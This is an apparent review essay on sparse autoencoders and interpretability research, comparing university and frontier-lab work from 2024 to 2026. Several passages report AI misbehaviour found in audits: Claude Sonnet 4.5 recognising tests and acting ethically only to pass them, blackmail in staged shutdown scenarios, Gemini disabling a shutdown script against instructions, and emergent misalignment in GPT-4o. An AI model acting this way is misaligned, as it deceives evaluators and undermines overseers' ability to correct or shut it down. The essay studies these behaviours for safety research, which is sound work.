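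The team found that this produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly, using topic models, or counting phrases. Human raters also found the hypotheses more helpful.

A latent may predict an outcome well without explaining it. One SAE trained on speeches in the US Congress had latents for tax cuts for the wealthy, for North Dakota and for people named Katie or Kathryn. The North Dakota latent could predict a speaker's party simply because of who represents the state. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* therefore lets researchers adjust for other variables when they select latents. For example, they could compare speakers from the same state.

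*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends pairing a large set of hypotheses with an equally large set of tests. It uses an SAE trained on other text, so the list of possible concepts doesn't depend on the data under study. The researcher still has to correct for the number of tests, because if 10,000 latents had no relation to an outcome such as clicks, about 500 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

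This work needs little computing power, because the texts can be short and each one gives a single vector. A suitable outcome and a collection of texts are harder to get. Medical records and transcripts of bail hearings are possible sources, and academics who work with hospitals and courts may be better placed than an AI company to use them.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues, who developed the headline method, offer a broader explanation for the mixed record of SAEs. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), they argue that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. In the unsuccessful studies, researchers start with a concept, such as flattery, and try to detect it or make a model produce it. In the successful ones, they start with a question and look for a concept that answers it. The concept itself may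 be familiar, as when a researcher knows what surprise is but not that it predicts clicks.

They attribute the failures to information lost in reconstruction, which leaves a classifier that uses latents with less to work with than one that uses the original activations. In discovery, the researcher mainly needs a manageable list of precise candidates and can check each one afterwards. A latent that fires on only half of the headlines about protests would make a bad detector, but it could still suggest the right hypothesis, which the researcher can then test with a better detector.

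The paper's positive evidence is fairly thin. One of its two main examples is the headline method, which the same five people developed. The other is Anthropic's study of how a model performs tasks such as rhyming. After the model wrote a line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line, which ended in "rabbit". Anthropic's experiments supported the conclusion that the model had planned the rhyme. Few people would have known to look for this, so it is a good example of discovery. But Anthropic used transcoders, which Peng and colleagues count as SAEs for this purpose.

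Arora and colleagues' results also suggest that researchers might be able to make such discoveries with neurons. Reproducing a known circuit is easier than finding a new one, so this remains uncertain. In a fairer test, two teams would study the same unfamiliar behaviour for the same number of hours, one using latents and the other neurons, and researchers would count the explanations that held up in further experiments. Asking a language model for hypotheses is another rival method, and it is likely to improve as language models do.

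Absorption can also make researchers miss concepts. If several specialised latents have absorbed parts of a general one, the general latent will predict the outcome less well, and the statistical model may not select it. Testing the selected hypotheses afterwards can rule out false ones, but it can't recover a concept that was never selected.

Some studies don't fall clearly on either side of the distinction. Marks and colleagues' method can remove a bias that nobody has named, but they tested it on a bias they had chosen. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs sometimes do well with known concepts, citing Arad and colleagues' reply to AxBench. The distinction is still a good guide to where SAEs have looked useful. It also suggests that much of the promising work suits universities, because that work depends more on data and careful checking than on GPUs.

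### From small models to larger ones

Llama 3.1 8B has more than 100 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M, so the two circuit studies give some evidence on whether findings carry over to larger models. In both models, small groups of latents explained subject-verb agreement, and entries of the MLP's output were a poor substitute for latents. The earlier result therefore held in the larger model, but correcting its interpretation required a better choice of neurons, not just a larger model.

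Absorption has been tested in a narrower range of models, from 0.5 to 2.6 billion parameters. The proof depends on sparsity and on one feature always accompanying another, neither of which requires a small model. Since wider SAEs had more absorption, the large dictionaries companies train for their biggest models could be especially prone to it.

The clearest comparison of model sizes comes from protein research. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the same dictionary size and number of active latents on two versions of ESM-2, one with 8 million parameters and one with 3 billion, and looked for 476 biological concepts.

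| SAE design | Concepts found, 8 million parameters | Concepts found, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 95 | 233 |
| Matryoshka | 72 | 233 |

SAEs found biological concepts in both the small and the larger protein model, but fewer than half as many in the small one. The choice of model mattered far more than SAE design, so a group that wanted to find more biological concepts would have gained more from a larger model than from another new design.

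The larger model takes up about 6 GB, so it fits on a consumer GPU. In June 2026, *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) used an SAE on a protein model with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-5 had described all 16,384 of the SAE's latents. In August 2026, *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) still studied the version with 8 million parameters. The small model makes it easy to train an SAE on every layer and to compare the results with *InterPLM*, and a shortage of GPUs is unlikely to be the reason for using it.

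### Behaviour that small models lack

Researchers can't find the cause of a behaviour in a model that doesn't have it. Some of the behaviours that matter most for safety may appear only in capable models. One is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which Anthropic examined in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another is how an agent behaves over a long task, such as whether it abandons its instructions after hours of work. Pythia-70M, which EleutherAI trained only to continue text, can't carry out such a task. None of the case studies above tests either behaviour.

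Stronger open-weight models have removed part of this limit. By 2026 researchers could use released SAEs on models with 27 billion and 70 billion parameters, run larger models through NDIF, or trace neurons without any SAE. Reading activations from a long task also takes fairly little compute and storage. Llama 3.3 70B would process a 100,000-token transcript in about a minute on four A100s running at 40% of their top speed, and the activations from one layer would fill 1.6 gigabytes.

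University researchers made only partial use of these options. Arora et al. used Llama 3.1 8B in 2026, while Korznikov et al. and Jørgensen and Hansen used Gemma 2. Both models date from 2024. They were convenient because SAEs, descriptions and published results already existed for them, but using them made researchers less likely to find behaviours that only newer models have.

SAEs trained on ordinary text may not work well on an agent's transcripts. Marks and colleagues trained theirs on the first 128 tokens of each document. Google DeepMind found that even Gemma Scope's SAEs improved at detecting harmful requests after further training on conversations. To study long tasks, a university group would therefore need realistic transcripts from a capable open-weight model, and probably new SAEs trained on them.

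## What the frontier labs chose to study, and the dispute over what universities should do

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the capable models and agent transcripts that university groups lacked. In 2024 they used this advantage mainly to train SAEs that were larger or had better reconstruction. From 2025 they put more effort into explaining particular behaviours of their own models, often without SAEs.

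### Anthropic's path from dictionaries to audits

Bricken and colleagues had found readable latents in a one-layer model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method also worked on a commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Some latents responded to one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in both text and images, although the team had trained the SAEs only on text. Others responded to flattery, deception or security flaws in code, though the team cautioned that a model can represent lies without telling any.

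Many latents in the larger dictionaries never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens. The share was about 2% in the smallest SAE and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many latents that fired.

Templeton and colleagues also had no direct measure of success. They used training loss to tune the SAEs and wrote that they had little confidence it was the best choice. Anthropic had plenty of compute and published the work on its own website, yet it relied on the same kind of score as university groups. Limited compute and publication rewards therefore do not explain well why those scores are popular.

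In 2025 Anthropic turned to circuits. Its researchers traced multi-step reasoning, rhyme planning and multilingual processing in Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to the commentary *J-Space* (2026). They used transcoders, so the work grew directly out of SAE research.

An audit later that year used a much simpler method. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it in staged situations where it could do harm, such as by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% on these tests. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains in its December 2025 statement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that this result was misleading because Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

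Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which had five people, used steering to suppress this recognition. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes the method. The researchers recorded activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" and on one like "you are talking to a real user", then subtracted the difference while the model took the tests:

x′ = x − β(a₁ − a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the activations on the two prompts, and β sets the strength of the edit. The measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. SAEs did not beat this direction, although many researchers had hoped they would supply cleaner directions for abstract concepts.

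The 8% is a rough guide to how Sonnet 4.5 would behave outside a test. The subtracted direction might have contained something related to misbehaviour, though the DeepMind team doubts this. Several other directions also stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead to blackmail, so the result depended on which direction the researchers used. The calculation needed almost no compute, but it did need the activations of Sonnet 4.5, which a university could not have obtained with any number of GPUs.

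### Anthropic's tools and system cards in 2026

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool that describes activations in ordinary text. Its corresponding author, Subhash Kantamneni, had earlier led the MIT comparison of SAEs with probes. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the language model. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second estimates the original activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, as it does for an SAE, but the information must pass through text instead of a short list of latents.

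Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of whether these autoencoders (NLAs) help an auditor find a model's hidden motive. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive that made it do odd things, like put chocolate into every recipe. An auditor with NLAs identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data. Without NLAs, the success rate was below 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

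SAEs are supposed to suit discovery tasks like this one, so the result may count against them more than losing to a linear probe would. But NLAs also failed most of the time, and in earlier experiments auditors using other interpretability tools had succeeded by tracing the behaviour to its training data.

NLA descriptions sometimes include made-up details, and NLAs take a lot of compute to run because they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation. At 300 tokens per activation, describing every activation at one layer for a 100,000-token transcript would require 30 million tokens.

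In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic presented a cheaper method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. For each layer, the researchers calculate

J = average of ∂h′/∂h

where h is the activation at that layer on one token and h′ is the final layer's activation on the same token or a later one. They average over many pairs of tokens in 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by J, and then applying the model's usual output step, ranks every token in the vocabulary. When Sonnet 4.5 read some suspicious search results, the top words indicated a prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack a model. The lens can miss concepts that have no single token.

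Anthropic continued to use SAEs alongside other tools, including in the audits it publishes with its models. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on "white-box" methods, which use a model's internals. A summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, describes an SAE applied about two thirds of the way through the model, with latents for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June also included a new kind of SAE.

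The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports a more systematic check. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge then scored how much the model's internal recognition of a test had influenced its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10, compared with 32% to 36% for three recent models. cheema complains that the card gives little information about whether this recognition made the model behave better or worse.

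Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. Suppressing evaluation awareness made Sonnet 4.5 look worse, but Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes a 2026 study by Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers in which Gemini took more unethical actions when it treated an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a hacking contest. Even with its access to Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had a clearer measure of how often the model recognised tests than of how this affected its behaviour.

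### OpenAI's dictionary, sparse models and misalignment

OpenAI also began by studying scale. Its June 2024 dictionary for GPT-4 had 16 million latents but still lost much of the information the model uses to predict text.

A year later, OpenAI researchers used an SAE to explain emergent misalignment. When they trained GPT-4o to give bad advice in one narrow area, it began to misbehave in unrelated areas too. They compared latents before and after the training and found one that seemed to represent a toxic character. Strengthening it made an ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. This is a good example of using SAEs for discovery, because the researchers did not need to guess the concept in advance.

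In November 2025 OpenAI tried to avoid the need for SAEs by training language models in which most weights were zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. Researchers could trace small circuits directly, such as one that chooses the correct closing quotation mark in Python code. They struggled to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

OpenAI chose very small models for this project because the question required training new models from scratch, and small ones were easier to understand. Access played no part in the choice, since OpenAI could study GPT-4o's internals. A university group that chooses a small model may have equally good reasons.

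### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on new SAE designs and on Gemma Scope. In March 2025, after its probing experiment on harmful intent, its interpretability team gave SAEs lower priority. The team still saw some use in them, but later wrote that they had not seemed useful enough to justify the work the field was putting into them.

The December 2025 statement is harsher about how the team had measured progress. The team had tried to improve reconstruction at a given level of sparsity, and came to regard this as a significant tactical error. Nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be, or what a smaller but still substantial error meant for any use of the latents. Nanda said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024.

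The team learned more once it tested SAEs on particular tasks. It had predicted, for instance, that probes on a few latents would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. It also found that SAEs were good for generating unexpected explanations.

In December the team applied this lesson to all its research. It dropped reverse-engineering whole networks as its main goal and now starts from a safety problem. It then looks for what it calls a proxy task, an objective test on a current model that stands in for the problem in future ones. For example, to work on whether future models will behave differently when tested, researchers can try to suppress a current model's awareness that it is being evaluated. They try prompting, steering and probes first, and develop a new method only if these fail.

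Sometimes the simplest methods are enough to explain a model's behaviour. In one of the team's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer and could disable a script that would shut it down before it finished. It sometimes did so, even when instructed not to. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, without examining its activations, and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

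Google DeepMind continued to support SAE research, releasing Gemma Scope 2, its largest suite, in the same month as the statement. The team said it was still excited about using SAEs to find evidence that a model was scheming, though it thought plenty of people were already working on this.

The team attributes part of the problem to taste. It sees a strong bias among interpretability researchers, itself included, towards "fancy" methods that are intellectually satisfying. It also expects too many people to do curiosity-led basic science because they enjoy it. If researchers at a company preferred complicated new methods anyway, conference rewards can only partly explain the same preference at universities.

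### How the sectors compare

The table describes typical work from 2024 to 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | University groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main questions | Do SAEs work on a commercial model? Later, why does Claude behave as it does? | Do SAEs scale to GPT-4? Later, what causes misalignment? | Which SAE design reconstructs best? Later, which method solves a practical problem? | Do SAEs beat simple baselines? What do circuits and latents reveal? |
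| Models | Claude 3 Sonnet to Claude Mythos 5.2 | GPT-4, GPT-4o and very small sparse models | Gemma and Gemini | Pythia, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and protein models |
| Data access | Training runs, audits and some users' conversations | Its own closed models | Gemini's training transcripts | Public text, labelled datasets and scientific databases |
| Publication | Own website, system cards, invited reviews | Preprints and company posts | Preprints, conferences and blog posts | Mostly preprints and conferences |
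| Test of success | Reconstruction and readable latents, then findings in audits | Reconstruction, then changes in behaviour | Reconstruction, then results on practical tasks | Comparison with baselines, circuit faithfulness, matches with known biology |

In 2024 the labs were not obviously asking broader questions than university groups were. All three companies concentrated on making SAEs larger or more accurate, while Marks and colleagues were tracing circuits and correcting a biased classifier on Pythia-70M. The labs' compute mattered most for testing whether SAEs work on very large models, which nobody else could have done at the time.

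The bigger difference between lab and university research appeared in 2025, when the labs began to study behaviours in their newest models. This work depended more on access to those models than on compute.

The columns also overlap. Some of the examples of good practice in the Google DeepMind team's December statement are MATS projects that the team supervised. In one, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando used SAEs to study why models make things up. They came across latents that seemed to show whether a model recognised a person or thing well enough to recall facts about it. Changing these latents could make the model invent an answer instead of saying that it didn't know, or refuse a question it could have answered.

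### What only insiders can study

The DeepMind team credits the success of Lindsey's group partly to good judgement and partly to being among the first to examine new frontier models. Almost anything such a group looks at may be new, while an outside group that studies Gemma 2 two years after its release has to find something everyone else has missed.

Labs also hold the records of how their models trained. Nanda's team has looked through transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. It found some evaluation awareness and several strange expressions of frustration. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 481 million transcripts from training, evaluations and other internal work when it searched for cases where Claude had reached the internet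 by mistake.

Such records let a lab check whether a finding on a test also holds in real use. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. Outsiders can run an open-weight model on the benchmark, but they rarely have a comparable set of real conversations.

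University researchers have substitutes for some of this. They can train an open-weight model on invented documents until it shows evaluation awareness, then study that model. Anthropic released its NLA code and trained NLAs for several open models, and Neuronpedia hosts Jacobian lenses. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream* (2026), announced an improved lens in October, developed with the MIT Media Lab.

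The Jacobian lens also took little compute to reproduce. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested and Nanda apparently wrote, includes a replication with two MATS scholars on Qwen 3.6 27B that used 25 short texts instead of 1,000. A rougher version for a 397-billion-parameter model took about an hour on eight H200s. But Anthropic had shared a draft with the reviewer before publication, an advantage few university groups had.

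A reader of the review then set an evaluation plan and tested a released lens on a smaller Qwen model, to see whether it could detect when the model had followed a hint without mentioning it. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple method based on word frequencies scored 0.690, a difference smaller than the margin the reader had set. Outsiders could therefore check a lab's new tool against a simple baseline quickly and with little hardware, as they had eventually done with SAEs.

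### The labs' own incentives

Companies have commercial reasons to study some problems before others. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and NLAs helped Anthropic find the training data responsible. Alibaba's Qwen team had already presented its SAEs partly as a way to fix the same kind of fault. Companies can put such fixes straight into their products, which university groups usually don't have.

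Commercial interests also affect what a lab publishes. Templeton and colleagues didn't disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and left the units off some graphs, for safety and competitive reasons. Other researchers could not repeat the work or calculate its cost.

A company that wants the public to trust its models benefits from appearing to understand them. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, raised this concern when Anthropic published the Sonnet dictionaries in May 2024. Casper admired the experiments but thought they were largely selected examples. Anthropic had not compared SAE edits with other ways of changing a model, and it did not submit its interpretability work for peer review. Casper was starting to wonder whether "safety washing" explained the research programme better than practical safety did.

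Two weeks earlier, Casper had listed ten things the paper might do and given a probability for each. Together, the probabilities implied that it would do about 3.7 of them. Casper judged that it did three, including everything Casper had considered more likely than not, so by this count the paper was only a mild disappointment. The complaint about missing comparisons was stronger, and AxBench later partly supported it by showing that simple methods steered models better than SAE latents did.

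Other researchers replied that it was important to know whether SAEs worked on large models, and that outsiders could not run that experiment. Casper had also linked Anthropic's publicity to a venture capital firm's claim that recent advances had solved AI's "black box" problem. A commenter answered that Anthropic had been clear about how much remained to be done and that the venture capital firm was to blame. Casper agreed that these points were basically fair, but still thought broad claims about SAEs had contributed to the misunderstanding.

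Casper cited a university-led paper by Marks and colleagues as an example of what was missing, because it tested SAEs on a task of practical interest. So in 2024 a group working on a very small model had come closer to a practical test than Anthropic had with a commercial model.

Anthropic later addressed much of the criticism in practice. It compared NLAs with other tools on a fixed task and used several methods in real audits. It also published outside comments on the Jacobian lens. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Anthropic changed its report partly in response to their questions. Invited reviewers are less independent than anonymous ones, but the review that Anthropic requested still questioned the evidence on blackmail and found little proof that the lens could detect hidden deception in practice.

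The publicity also continued. *J-Space* responded to the news that Anthropic had read Claude's thoughts with "Again?" Anthropic had subtitled its announcement of NLAs "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", although the same page warned that the descriptions could be wrong.

Google DeepMind's team anticipated a similar suspicion about its change of direction and denied that it needed to prove itself useful to Google, saying it had a lot of freedom. Employees would be expected to say this, but the new approach closely resembles what Casper and others outside the companies had been asking for.

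### Google DeepMind's advice to outsiders

The DeepMind team wants more of the interpretability researchers who share its goals, in universities and in industry, to follow its approach. It argues that simple methods need less compute and engineering, so they help outsiders even more than insiders. It also recommends new subjects such as reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. It thinks researchers can have a large effect much more easily by studying these models than by studying SAEs.

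The evidence supports the argument about simple methods. Difference in means beat SAEs in AxBench, and Arora and colleagues closed most of the gap between neurons and SAEs by choosing better neurons. Both results came from researchers with university positions, and neither required training an SAE.

A method that takes little compute is not enough if the interesting behaviour occurs only in a closed model. No university could have carried out the team's main example, the Sonnet 4.5 audit. The team says it left its own advantages out of the advice, so readers have to judge which projects are possible without them.

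Following the advice could also make a paper harder to publish. The team tells researchers they don't have to invent something new, since finding out which existing method solves a new problem is already a contribution. In principle, this also counts as a contribution under conference instructions, but a student would still depend on reviewers to see the originality in a paper whose best method is an ordinary prompt.

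The team's distrust of very small models has some support. In Heap and colleagues' tests, automated interpretability scores looked more trustworthy on the smallest Pythia models than on the largest. But Marks and colleagues' findings about circuits in Pythia-70M largely held up in Llama 3.1 8B. It seems reasonable to look for a mechanism in a small model first, provided someone then looks for it in a larger one.

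The team is also wary of models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, because these models may have quirks that natural models lack, but it welcomes them for studying hidden goals that the researchers already know. Such models are among the few ways outsiders can study these behaviours, so following this advice strictly would leave universities with little to work on.

### Bau's defence of curiosity

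David Bau of Northeastern University answered Nanda at a NeurIPS workshop. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) divides interpretability research into three kinds. The first looks for gaps between a model's output and its internal representations, for example to detect deception. The second helps people learn from AI. Bau considers this kind the most important and says researchers do too little of it. The third investigates basic scientific questions, such as what thinking is, now that people can take apart an example of intelligence other than their own.

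Bau compares this last kind to Galileo's decision to point a telescope at the sky when its obvious use was spotting ships. A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he was already trying to answer the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the text. He was defending long-term work on important questions, even when nobody can name a practical use for the answer.

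The disagreement with Google DeepMind is therefore smaller than the titles suggest. The team also values curiosity, but it wants researchers to check after perhaps two weeks whether they have found anything, then confirm any finding with an objective test. The test can be as simple as predicting an experiment's result. Chanin and colleagues' study of absorption would pass, because editing the latent for "short" had the effect their explanation implied.

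The Sonnet 4.5 audit also gives Bau some support. Lindsey's team began by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards treating a test as real use, and they generally find objective tasks more useful at the end of a project than during it. The DeepMind team replies that the freedom to follow curiosity suits people with both excellent judgement and unexplored models, and that most readers don't have both. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether curiosity-driven research is productive without access to unexplored models.

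University research suggests that people can sometimes learn about the outside world by studying a model. Simon and Zou, for example, used one to find likely gaps in a protein database, which is close to Bau's second kind of research.

Google DeepMind's disappointing experience in 2024 is weaker evidence against curiosity-driven research than it first appears, because the team spent much of its effort improving a score that it could not connect to its ambitious scientific goal. More open exploration might have shown sooner what SAEs were good for, or it might have turned up interesting latents without showing whether they mattered.

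### Potts on theory, practical gains and safety

Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist and one of the researchers behind AxBench, wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) before Google DeepMind's December statement. It was his contribution to a meeting on the next five years of interpretability, to which Goodfire and Anthropic had invited academic and industry researchers. He asked for deeper theory, better analysis of things people care about, more improvements to actual models and less dependence on AI safety as a justification.

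Theory suits university groups because it needs little compute. Chanin and colleagues' proof, which explains why training encourages absorption, would have been just as useful to a company. However, a theorem about SAEs is most helpful when researchers can check that a real model meets its conditions. Group Bias Adaptation came with a proof of feature recovery, but it did badly in a synthetic test when its target frequencies were wrong.

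Companies are better placed than universities to improve models because they can trace a fault to the training data that caused it, change the data and retrain the model. University groups can show that a repair works on an open-weight model, but they usually depend on a company to adopt it.

Potts discussed safety last because he thought the sceptics' case was strongest there. In August 2025 he still could not name a clear safety success for interpretability. He gave the example of an update that made GPT-4o extremely flattering, a problem that OpenAI, as far as the public knew, had found and fixed by looking at the model's behaviour and training, without interpretability.

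The Sonnet 4.5 audit, which came soon afterwards, is a partial answer. It exposed a weakness in Anthropic's safety tests that ordinary testing had not resolved, but it did not make the model safer. Its method was much simpler than the theory Potts wanted. The audit does fit his view that a company should assess risk mainly through extensive behavioural testing, with interpretability as support.

His advice to look beyond safety fits some of the best university work with SAEs, including the studies of proteins and of patterns in text. Academics can get biological databases and social data, and they can do this work without waiting for access to the newest Claude or Gemini. Funding may hold them back, because a group that left safety would probably need sponsors other than the safety funders and labs that have supported SAE research.
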